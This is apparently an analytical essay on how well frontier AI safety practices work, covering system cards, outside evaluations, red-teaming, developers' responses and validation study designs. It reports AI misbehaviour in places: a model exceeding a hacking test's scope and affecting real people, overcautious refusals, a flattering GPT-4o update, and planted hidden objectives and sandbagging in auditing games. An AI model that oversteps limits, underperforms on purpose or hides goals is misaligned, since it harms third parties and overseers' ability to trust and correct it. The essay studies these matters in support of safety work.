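Readers can make some checks without special access. In the LessWrong post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a reader questioned a graph in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that gave the model a "Dishonesty rate" of 80%, the highest shown. The reader worried that people would draw false conclusions from the graph and asked for an investigation, but urged Anthropic not to respond by publishing less. The graph may be correct, but nobody could have questioned it if the card had left it out.

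Outsiders can check much less when they can't repeat a test. Anthropic's report for Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or complex planning. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, describes a similar problem with Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organisations evaluated the model. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and third parties still can't reproduce the claims that matter for safety. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card.

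Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account of a weapons test could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies show these details to an independent third party, which could publicly confirm that the testing was sound. That would add to the work of a small group of outside assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment as growing but still limited to a few specialised private evaluators and government agencies, with only a few developers taking part voluntarily.

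Timing also limits the value of this scrutiny. OpenAI published the o3 card on the day it released the model, and SecureBio's result came later. Outsiders who rely on a published card can correct the record, but too late to influence the original release decision, so their findings can reduce harm only if the company acts on them.

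## Whether developers act on evaluation findings

Even an accurate test reduces risk only if its result can change a developer's decision. *Audit Cards* (2025) makes the same point about audits and notes that much earlier research dealt with their technical side instead.

### A count of public responses

The largest study of what companies do with outsiders' findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in them.

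The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse. Each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the criteria the researchers had set in advance for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, Casper and colleagues looked for a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a mitigation only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly credited the finding. They found such mitigations for 25 findings and none for the other 154 (86%).

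Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. Companies could therefore almost always decide for themselves whether to respond.

### Silent fixes

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings counted as having no response. A company may fix a flaw quietly because announcing it would be embarrassing or would point attackers to the flaw. An evaluator may report a problem privately, and the company may fix it before launch and describe only the finished model. The company's own staff may also have found the same problem and see no reason to credit anyone else. All of these cases count as missing responses. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted this way, they acted on 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%.

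Developers update their models every few months, so some change follows almost every finding. Without the attribution rule, the researchers would have credited outsiders with many changes that were coming anyway. The rule doesn't remove this problem entirely, since a company can credit an outside finding for a fix it had already planned. A documented fix may also fail, or go unverified like OpenAI's fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak.

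The count also leaves out findings that never became public, which could be the ones companies act on most readily or most wanted to keep quiet.

The study is therefore better evidence of whether developers publicly account for findings than of whether they act on them. For about six in seven significant findings, a customer or regulator who reads the public record can't tell whether the developer fixed the problem without saying so or neglected it. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that companies would respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for responding to a finding, verifying the fix and following up.

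### Decisions that followed a test

The best-known case of a test changing a decision is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with filters meant to stop it from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this was the company's first deployment of these safeguards. In Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, people using the model had written much better plans than the control group. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later explained the company's strong biological safeguards by citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials", in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

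The tests probably at least brought forward Anthropic's decision to use the filters, because it had released earlier models without them and Amodei lists them among the safety measures that cost the company most commercially. Anthropic might still have turned them on without the trial, since it had already built and described such filters. Amodei's explanation is weaker evidence than a record from the time would be, because it comes from a reply to a critic in October 2026. He also gives a second reason, that Anthropic had seen and blocked attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons, so the trials may not be the only reason the company has kept the filters.

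Anthropic also didn't apply the filters everywhere. The Next Web reports that they were off in 133 million contractor chats over eleven months ending in April 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and Anthropic knows more about them, so the danger was probably lower. Still, someone who recorded only that Anthropic had added the filters would have missed this gap, which the company disclosed in August.

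Launches that a company delayed because of an outside evaluator's result are harder to find. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to allow for testing, not in response to what the tests found. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what the model could do, but that doesn't show that an outside test influenced the decision. The 25 responses documented in the Belfer Center study are better evidence that outsiders sometimes get developers to change a model or its safeguards.

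Companies can also respond by investigating. In August 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. Eleven weeks later Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines all nine transcripts. An investigation like this could lead to a better model, but it isn't itself a mitigation, so it wouldn't meet Casper's standard. The most definite change so far is to the hacking tests, in which AISI no longer gives models internet access by default.

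### How firmly frameworks bind

A safety framework is supposed to set out in advance what a company will do about a bad evaluation result. Most of the twelve frameworks METR compared include conditions for halting deployment or development, but these conditions constrain a company less if it can easily change them.

Anthropic has changed some of its commitments. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the third version of its framework drops its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that a second, weaker framework contains nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

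That defence has some merit, because a threshold written years ago may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that stops alone may simply fall behind less careful rivals. But the more freely a company can revise its commitments, the less outsiders can predict from its framework what a bad result will lead to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how the company reviews and redacts such reports. Updates like these may be improvements, but they make it harder to hold a company to its earlier commitments.

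Zhu's finding that companies have loosened their frameworks is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's criticism of them, but both rely largely on what companies have published. A harder test is whether a company follows its framework when doing so would mean giving up an important launch, and there is little public evidence on this.

### Days of access

Outside evaluators can influence a launch only if they get the model early enough to find problems and leave the company time to act. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles the testing durations that developers and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results.

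| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
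| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice says that at least 20 business days of testing, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the testing periods in the table is that long. Many companies don't disclose their testing periods, so those in the table may not be typical. Some older exercises lasted longer, such as the red-teaming of GPT-4o, which began about two and a half months before launch.

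METR had the longest of these periods, for GPT-5. It received a first version of the model on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model six days later, on August 7. That could be enough time to adjust a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

Giving evaluators only a short time with a model can also prevent them from reaching any finding. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers, received two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the launch on February 5. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop. This is probably the refusal that Heidari and colleagues attribute to evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The two explanations are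 compatible, because evaluators have to design better tests when a model keeps recognising the existing ones.

Developers often give evaluators an earlier version of the model than the one they launch. METR tested an earlier checkpoint (a saved version from training) of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing an early version gives the company more time to fix problems, but a clean result may not hold for the final model. The best arrangement would be to test an early version thoroughly and then repeat the most important tests on the final one, but most of these evaluators did not have enough time to do both.

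How much information evaluators get matters too. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through the same kind of interface that customers' software uses, with a little extra information from Anthropic. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and on what Anthropic had told it. An evaluator in this position has little basis for advising against a launch, even if a launch would be unwise.

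### Rights to publish

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models' capabilities since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three cover Chinese models that it tested without the companies' involvement. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it depends on developers for early access, which usually comes with conditions on what it can publish.

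These conditions vary widely. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR could publish it without their approval. In other agreements, the developer can withdraw and block a critical report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that such exit clauses encourage companies to take part but may leave the public with only a statement that a review took place. According to the paper, a guarantee that developers can't block findings matters more than the length of the report.

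Redactions can also leave outsiders with a conclusion they can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined in a letter of December 4 to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

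Anthropic's reason is credible, because METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and competitors would want to know how. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive kinds.

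Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

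These two judgements are consistent. A model with harmful aims can't cause a catastrophe if it lacks the ability, so the risk can be low even when nobody knows the model's aims. But that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, whereas good evidence of alignment might carry over to the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A "low risk" verdict, like a clean red-team result, means little if a dangerous model would probably have received it too. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

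The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, which is weak evidence that the company will allow criticism to be published.

METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by information that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

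METR's reviews have changed what Anthropic writes. METR reviewed an original and a revised version of both the research report and a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) expected the public sabotage report to follow the revised version. But the first version of the sabotage report is dated February 11, six days after the model's launch, so METR's review of it came too late to affect the release.

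In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but this time it thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is severe, so a disagreement over whether a model has crossed it matters even when both organizations think current risk is low. Because METR has agreed with the overall conclusion each time, these reviews don't show what Anthropic would do if an outside reviewer called a model too dangerous to release.

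### Evaluators inside the companies

Several evaluators now want to work inside the companies throughout development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses internally before release. These risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, so an outsider who receives a finished model for a week can't assess them.

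Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a six-person METR team employee-like access. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. It can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish. The METR terms clearly improve on those of the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

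A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning.
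- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

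Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, although contract work can still make a model safer.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot in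 ways that could prevent it from answering its main questions.

It is too early to know whether embedded evaluators influence more decisions than outside ones do. A list of serious problems that evaluators raised and the company's own tests missed would be better evidence than the number of reports the evaluators publish. For each problem, the list would need to show when the evaluators raised it, what the company did about it, and whether the fix held up when the evaluators tested again.

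Using Casper's 14% as a baseline for embedded evaluators could mislead. Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers may get a problem fixed in an afternoon by talking to them, and neither side may ever publish it. The share of findings with a public, attributed response could then stay low or even fall, even if the arrangement were working very well. For a fair comparison, the evaluators would need to log those conversations too and publish at least the totals.

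The most informative case would be one in which evaluators object to a model's launch or internal use and the company has a strong commercial reason to proceed. If the company waits, and records show it had planned to proceed, that would be much better evidence of the evaluators' influence than another review in which everyone agrees the risk is low.

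## Expert opinion, convention and ritual

Because few studies measure outcomes, companies and regulators often justify a safety practice by pointing to the experts who endorse it. Experts may know things that no trial has tested, but if nobody has measured whether a practice reduces harm, they are mostly judging whether it sounds sensible. Some sociologists argue that organisations keep certain practices because the practices look responsible, whether or not they work.

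### What experts have endorsed

The best-known survey dates from spring 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices that leading AI developers might adopt. The 51 who replied (55.4%) used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Practice | Agree | Strongly agree | Mean rating |
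|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 98.0% | 86.3% | 1.88 |
| Third-party audits of models | 98.0% | 84.3% | 1.80 |
| External red-teaming | 98.0% | 82.4% | 1.76 |
| Publishing results of internal risk assessments | 86.5% | 54.1% | 1.43 |
| Staged release | 92.2% | 49.0% | 1.33 |

System cards were not on the list, although one respondent suggested adding them. The closest item was publishing the results of risk assessments, which only 37 people rated because that item was optional.

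The main problem with these figures is that respondents approved of almost everything, so the survey can't do much to separate the good practices from the rest. The average practice had 85.2% support, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. The response rate matters less, because even if all 41 people who didn't reply had opposed red-teaming, 54% of those invited would still have supported it.

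Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their survey statements raised agreement, and they didn't ask respondents for their reasons. Someone might have endorsed red-teaming after seeing it work, or because it seemed cheap and might help. The wording let respondents agree on a practice without agreeing on what should follow from it. Nearly everyone wanted dangerous-capability evaluations, but Schuett and colleagues noted that nobody had settled exactly what a developer should do if it found a dangerous capability.

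About half the survey's respondents worked at AI companies, and many of the 50 practices it listed were things those companies already did or planned to do. Company employees gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people in civil society (1.36). They may have known from experience that the practices work, or they may simply have been used to them.

A later survey came closer to asking about effectiveness. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures against large-scale risks from AI, and 76 replied (25%). The three highest-rated measures each had more than 60% agreement in every area of risk: incident reporting combined with sharing of security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The researchers told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out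 well, but in practice outside evaluators have often had about a week with a model. The ratings therefore describe how well a measure could work under good conditions, and Uuk and colleagues call for evidence on outcomes.

The larger *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how severe the risks are, who is vulnerable and who is responsible. It didn't cover whether any countermeasure works, and suggests a separate study for that.

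### Forecasts with a known answer

In the Active Site trial, novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without language models. Forecasts about the trial can be scored against its result, unlike the opinion that companies should red-team their models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecast of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

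| Group | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The overall forecast for novices without models was reasonable, since the result of a trial this size is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 15%. For novices with models, the median forecast of 27% was much too high, since the result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%.

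Virologists know this kind of work best, yet they overestimated the novices most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the techniques are for a beginner. But they did no worse than the superforecasters at predicting how much models would help. The virologists' median forecasts imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The trial found no clear benefit. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so the evidence that superforecasters did better than virologists is only suggestive.

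Experts have also underestimated models. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Experts expected too little of models on this test and too much of them in a laboratory, so we can't correct their opinions just by assuming they are always too worried or always too relaxed.

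The same study has the most specific expert estimate of what safeguards achieve. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The estimate covers these measures together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of jailbreak protection. It's also practically impossible to check, because it would take centuries of counting epidemics to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.4% from one of 1.25%.

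Experts who forecast a trial poorly can still be right to recommend testing. If anything, their error is a reason to run more trials, because the results can surprise specialists. The forecasters learned a little from this trial. Of the 65 who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

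### Why untested practices spread

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers a sociological explanation for how practices spread without evidence. It argues that organisations adopt many formal structures because society considers them proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources and makes the organisation more likely to survive. If the structures interfere with the work, the organisation can keep them for show and do the work separately, which the paper calls decoupling. It then avoids inspecting the results closely, because an inspection might reveal the gap between the formal structures and the actual work.

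The safety frameworks of frontier developers fit part of this account. The twelve that METR compared share most of their main elements, which could be because companies copied whatever looked responsible or because they recognised the same good ideas. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of the research that followed Meyer and Rowan, warns that many researchers confused the spread of a practice with the growing similarity of organisations, and reversed cause and effect. Similar documents alone are therefore poor evidence of decoupling. Comparing what a company promises in its framework with what its staff do is more useful.

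Accounting professor Michael Power applied a related idea to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often check whether an organisation has a quality-control system and spend much less time checking the quality itself. Organisations then put effort into being easy to audit. When an audit fails to catch a scandal, the usual response is to demand more audits, so failure can strengthen the practice.

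In workplace safety, Drew Rae and David Provan (2019) distinguish safety work, the activities an organisation carries out in the name of safety, from the safety of work, which is whether people get hurt. A builder who fills in a risk form before climbing a ladder has done safety work, but the climb is no safer if nobody reads the form and the ladder is still loose. Rae and Provan allow that such work can still be useful, because it can express a commitment to safety or satisfy a regulator. But an organisation that can't tell these functions apart may think it is reducing injuries when it is mainly producing paperwork.

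*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, brought this kind of criticism to AI. Feffer also led the later experiment on red-teaming instructions. The 2024 paper examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what companies should report. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to harms that were easy to produce. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. The paper concludes that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

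That conclusion is narrower than the phrase suggests. In all six exercises, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues also accept that companies may do effective work in private. They object mainly to companies and officials who treat the word "red-teaming" as an assurance of safety. This is still a serious problem, because 98% of the experts in the 2023 survey endorsed a term that covers very different activities.

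Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that people came to accept developers' safety claims because developers visibly follow security routines, although the tools behind those routines can't support the claims. Even a simple program can have too many possible paths for anyone to test them all, and a language model accepts far more varied inputs. Repeated rounds of red-teaming and retraining therefore can't guarantee safety.

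They are right that testing offers no guarantee, but a guarantee is too high a standard. When the UK AI Security Institute's experts need hours instead of minutes to break a system, that improvement matters. Neither paper measured how much red-teaming has reassured the public or regulators, so the "theatre" half of the argument also lacks direct evidence.

### Signs of ritual

These accounts suggest three signs that a practice has become a ritual, all of which outsiders can at least partly check:

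- No result would stop the activity that the practice is supposed to control, such as a launch.
- The organisation measures success by effort, such as hours, testers or pages.
- When the practice fails, the organisation carries on with it unchanged.

Whether a company said beforehand which result would make it delay a launch is a better test of whether a practice is a ritual than whether the practice has ever stopped a launch, because every model so far may have been acceptable.

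The evidence on red-teaming is mixed. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led to a decision not to release the model, but red-teaming is supposed to work by finding and fixing problems before release. It is more worrying that, as Feffer and colleagues point out, a company's own team has a conflict of interest and an outside team usually has no power to block a release. Companies also tend to report effort, as OpenAI did with the GPU hours it spent searching for jailbreaks.

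Attack success rates are more informative than hours spent red-teaming, but they can be narrow too. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, and found that their ideas of risk tended to leave out who the user is and how harm can develop over a long conversation. Still, developers revise their defences when attacks succeed. OpenAI, for example, re-runs old jailbreaks against new models, which suggests that red-teaming is not only for show.

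Dangerous-capability evaluations look the least like a ritual. Their results have led developers to add safeguards, and researchers built harder biology tests once models had mastered the older ones. Their weakness is that the model reports Reed and colleagues examined didn't specify what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who answered the 2023 survey, thinks the problem has since got worse. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, he says that companies have backed away from promises to release models only with adequate safeguards, and now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". If a company will release a model regardless, even an accurate evaluation won't protect anyone from it. Anthropic did hold back Mythos Preview, so this isn't true of every model.

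Model and system cards show the signs of ritual most clearly. They usually come out too late to affect the launch, and researchers mostly judge them by length and completeness, which are measures of effort. If cards are meant to let outside experts check a company's work, we would need to know how often companies correct a model or a test after an outsider finds a problem in the card.

Staged release can change what a company does, but only if someone acts on what the early stages reveal. The early stage did not stop the flattering GPT-4o update from reaching full release, although OpenAI later rolled it back. Project Glasswing shows how easily effort can be mistaken for results, because far more flaws have been found than fixed.

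### The case for acting without proof

Defenders of these practices can accept most of this and still want companies to keep using them. Developers release new models faster than anyone can run and publish a trial like Active Site's. A company that waited for proof that its tests work would, in the meantime, have to release models untested or stop releasing them. Nobody has shown that releasing a model untested is safe, so it would be strange to require proof only from those who want tests.

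The potential harm is also large enough to justify measures that may not work. In the influenza scenario, the median expert thought safeguards would lower the chance of a major epidemic in 2028 by 0.85 percentage points. If such an epidemic killed at least 100,000 people, safeguards would avoid at least 850 expected deaths that year. If the true effect were a tenth as large, they would avoid at least 85. The experts may be badly wrong, but waiting for certainty could lead to avoidable deaths.

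This argument supports filters and jailbreak protection well, because they have a clear way to obstruct an attacker. It gives much weaker support to a model card section that nobody reads.

Another defence is that the practices require few resources. That is believable for cards, since one of Liang's co-authors wrote a detailed one in about 40 minutes, though a frontier system card must take far longer. It is harder to judge for red-teaming, because none of the six exercises came with a complete account of the resources it used, and two lasted six or seven months. Making models safer can also make them less useful. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which such attempts led one model to refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke. That refusal is trivial, but the same caution can hinder a doctor or a security researcher.

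Practising now may also build skills that developers will need when models are more dangerous. A team that has attacked several generations of models should be better at it than one hired after the first disaster. This possible benefit doesn't justify a practice that trains people badly. OpenAI's staff had an alarm before the Hugging Face break-in and still saw no need to stop the run.

The precautionary argument is a good reason to run a test, but it doesn't make a clean result reliable. Suppose a company would have held a model back but releases it because its red team found nothing serious. The company is then relying on the test as evidence, and if the test was weak, it may have done more harm than admitting that the risks were unknown. A company can avoid this by treating untested practices as extra protection and never as a reason to remove other protection.

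### Practices written into law

In Schuett and colleagues' simple model, companies experiment with different practices, some of these become recognised as best practice, standard-setters adopt them, and legislators turn the standards into law. They add that the steps often happen at the same time. No step requires anyone to test whether the practice works. Their survey was meant to help with the second step, and Uuk and colleagues aimed theirs at the European Union's code of practice, so expert opinion can become part of the rules without a study of outcomes.

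The US government made red-teaming official before the people doing it agreed on what it was. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned it eight times and directed federal agencies to write guidelines for it. Feffer and colleagues found that when the US standards agency NIST asked for comments, even companies experienced in red-teaming AI wanted a clearer definition. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but companies kept red-teaming, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that the practice is also part of the European Union's AI Act.

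A practice becomes harder to replace once a law names it. Companies hire people to carry it out, consultants sell it, and inspectors learn to check for it. An inspector can easily confirm that a red team met and wrote a report, but finding out whether the team would have caught a dangerous model takes much more work. A company that invents a better method may still have to pay for the old one, and dropping the old one could look careless even if the evidence supported the change.

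The European code suggests at least 20 business days for outside testing. This would help evaluators who now get a week, and it is easy to enforce. But it specifies only the time allowed, so a company could meet it by giving a weak team 20 days with a model.

California's SB 53 leaves companies more freedom, because each developer writes the framework it must follow. A company can therefore drop a method that doesn't work, but also a commitment that has become inconvenient. Legislators could reduce that risk and still let companies change methods by naming the danger a company must control, asking for evidence that its chosen method controls it, and setting a date to review the rule.

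## How validation studies could be designed

A study is good evidence that a safety practice works only if it could also have shown that the practice doesn't. Studies like this are possible for all four practices, mostly with methods that other fields already use. The table gives one design each for red-teaming, model cards and staged release, and two for dangerous-capability evaluations.

| Practice | Comparison | Outcome | Approximate size | Result that would count against the practice |
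|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Models with a planted flaw and clean copies | Flaws found and false alarms | At least 29 of each | The team misses many flaws, or reports as many in clean models |
| Capability evaluations | Forecasts made before release and a forecast of no change | Accuracy after release | 190 forecasts | The evaluations forecast no better |
| Capability evaluations | People with the new model, the previous one or only the internet | Tasks completed | 77 to 715 people per group | Test scores rise but people do no better |
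| Model cards | Readers with different cards or none | Choice of an unsuitable model | 385 people per group | Readers with cards choose just as badly |
| Staged release | Organisations admitted early or late by lottery | Serious flaws repaired | 150 organisations | Early access leads to no more repairs |

A study that finds no difference counts against a practice only if it was large enough to detect one. For uplift trials, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend 95% power instead of the usual 80%, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and claim there is no important effect only if the data rule out any that large. The same rule would suit studies of the other practices.

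### Planting flaws for a red team to find

Red-teamers can't say what share of a model's flaws they found, because nobody knows how many it has. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a flaw into a model and giving the model to a team that doesn't know what the flaw is.

In a 2025 experiment led by Samuel Marks, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 25%. All four teams examined the same model, so the experiment can't show how well they would detect a different flaw.

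*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version that AISI ran. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Even a perfect score on five models would have been good evidence only that the team's accuracy was at least about 55%.

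These limits come from the same reasoning as the rule of three. If a team finds all n planted flaws, the lowest detection rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies pⁿ = 0.05.

| Result | Detection rate it supports |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 of 10 | At least 74% |
| 29 of 29 | At least 90% |
| 45 of 46 | At least 90% |
| 59 of 59 | At least 95% |

A team that finds 28 of 28 flaws just fails to show a detection rate above 90%, because a team with a rate of exactly 90% would do the same 5.2% of the time, slightly more than the usual 5% threshold. Finding 29 of 29 would be enough, but a team that truly finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of doing so. For an 80% chance of showing that this team's detection rate is above 90%, the study would need roughly 180 flaws.

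The flaws must also differ from one another. Twenty-nine versions of the same flaw would mostly measure whether the team knows one trick.

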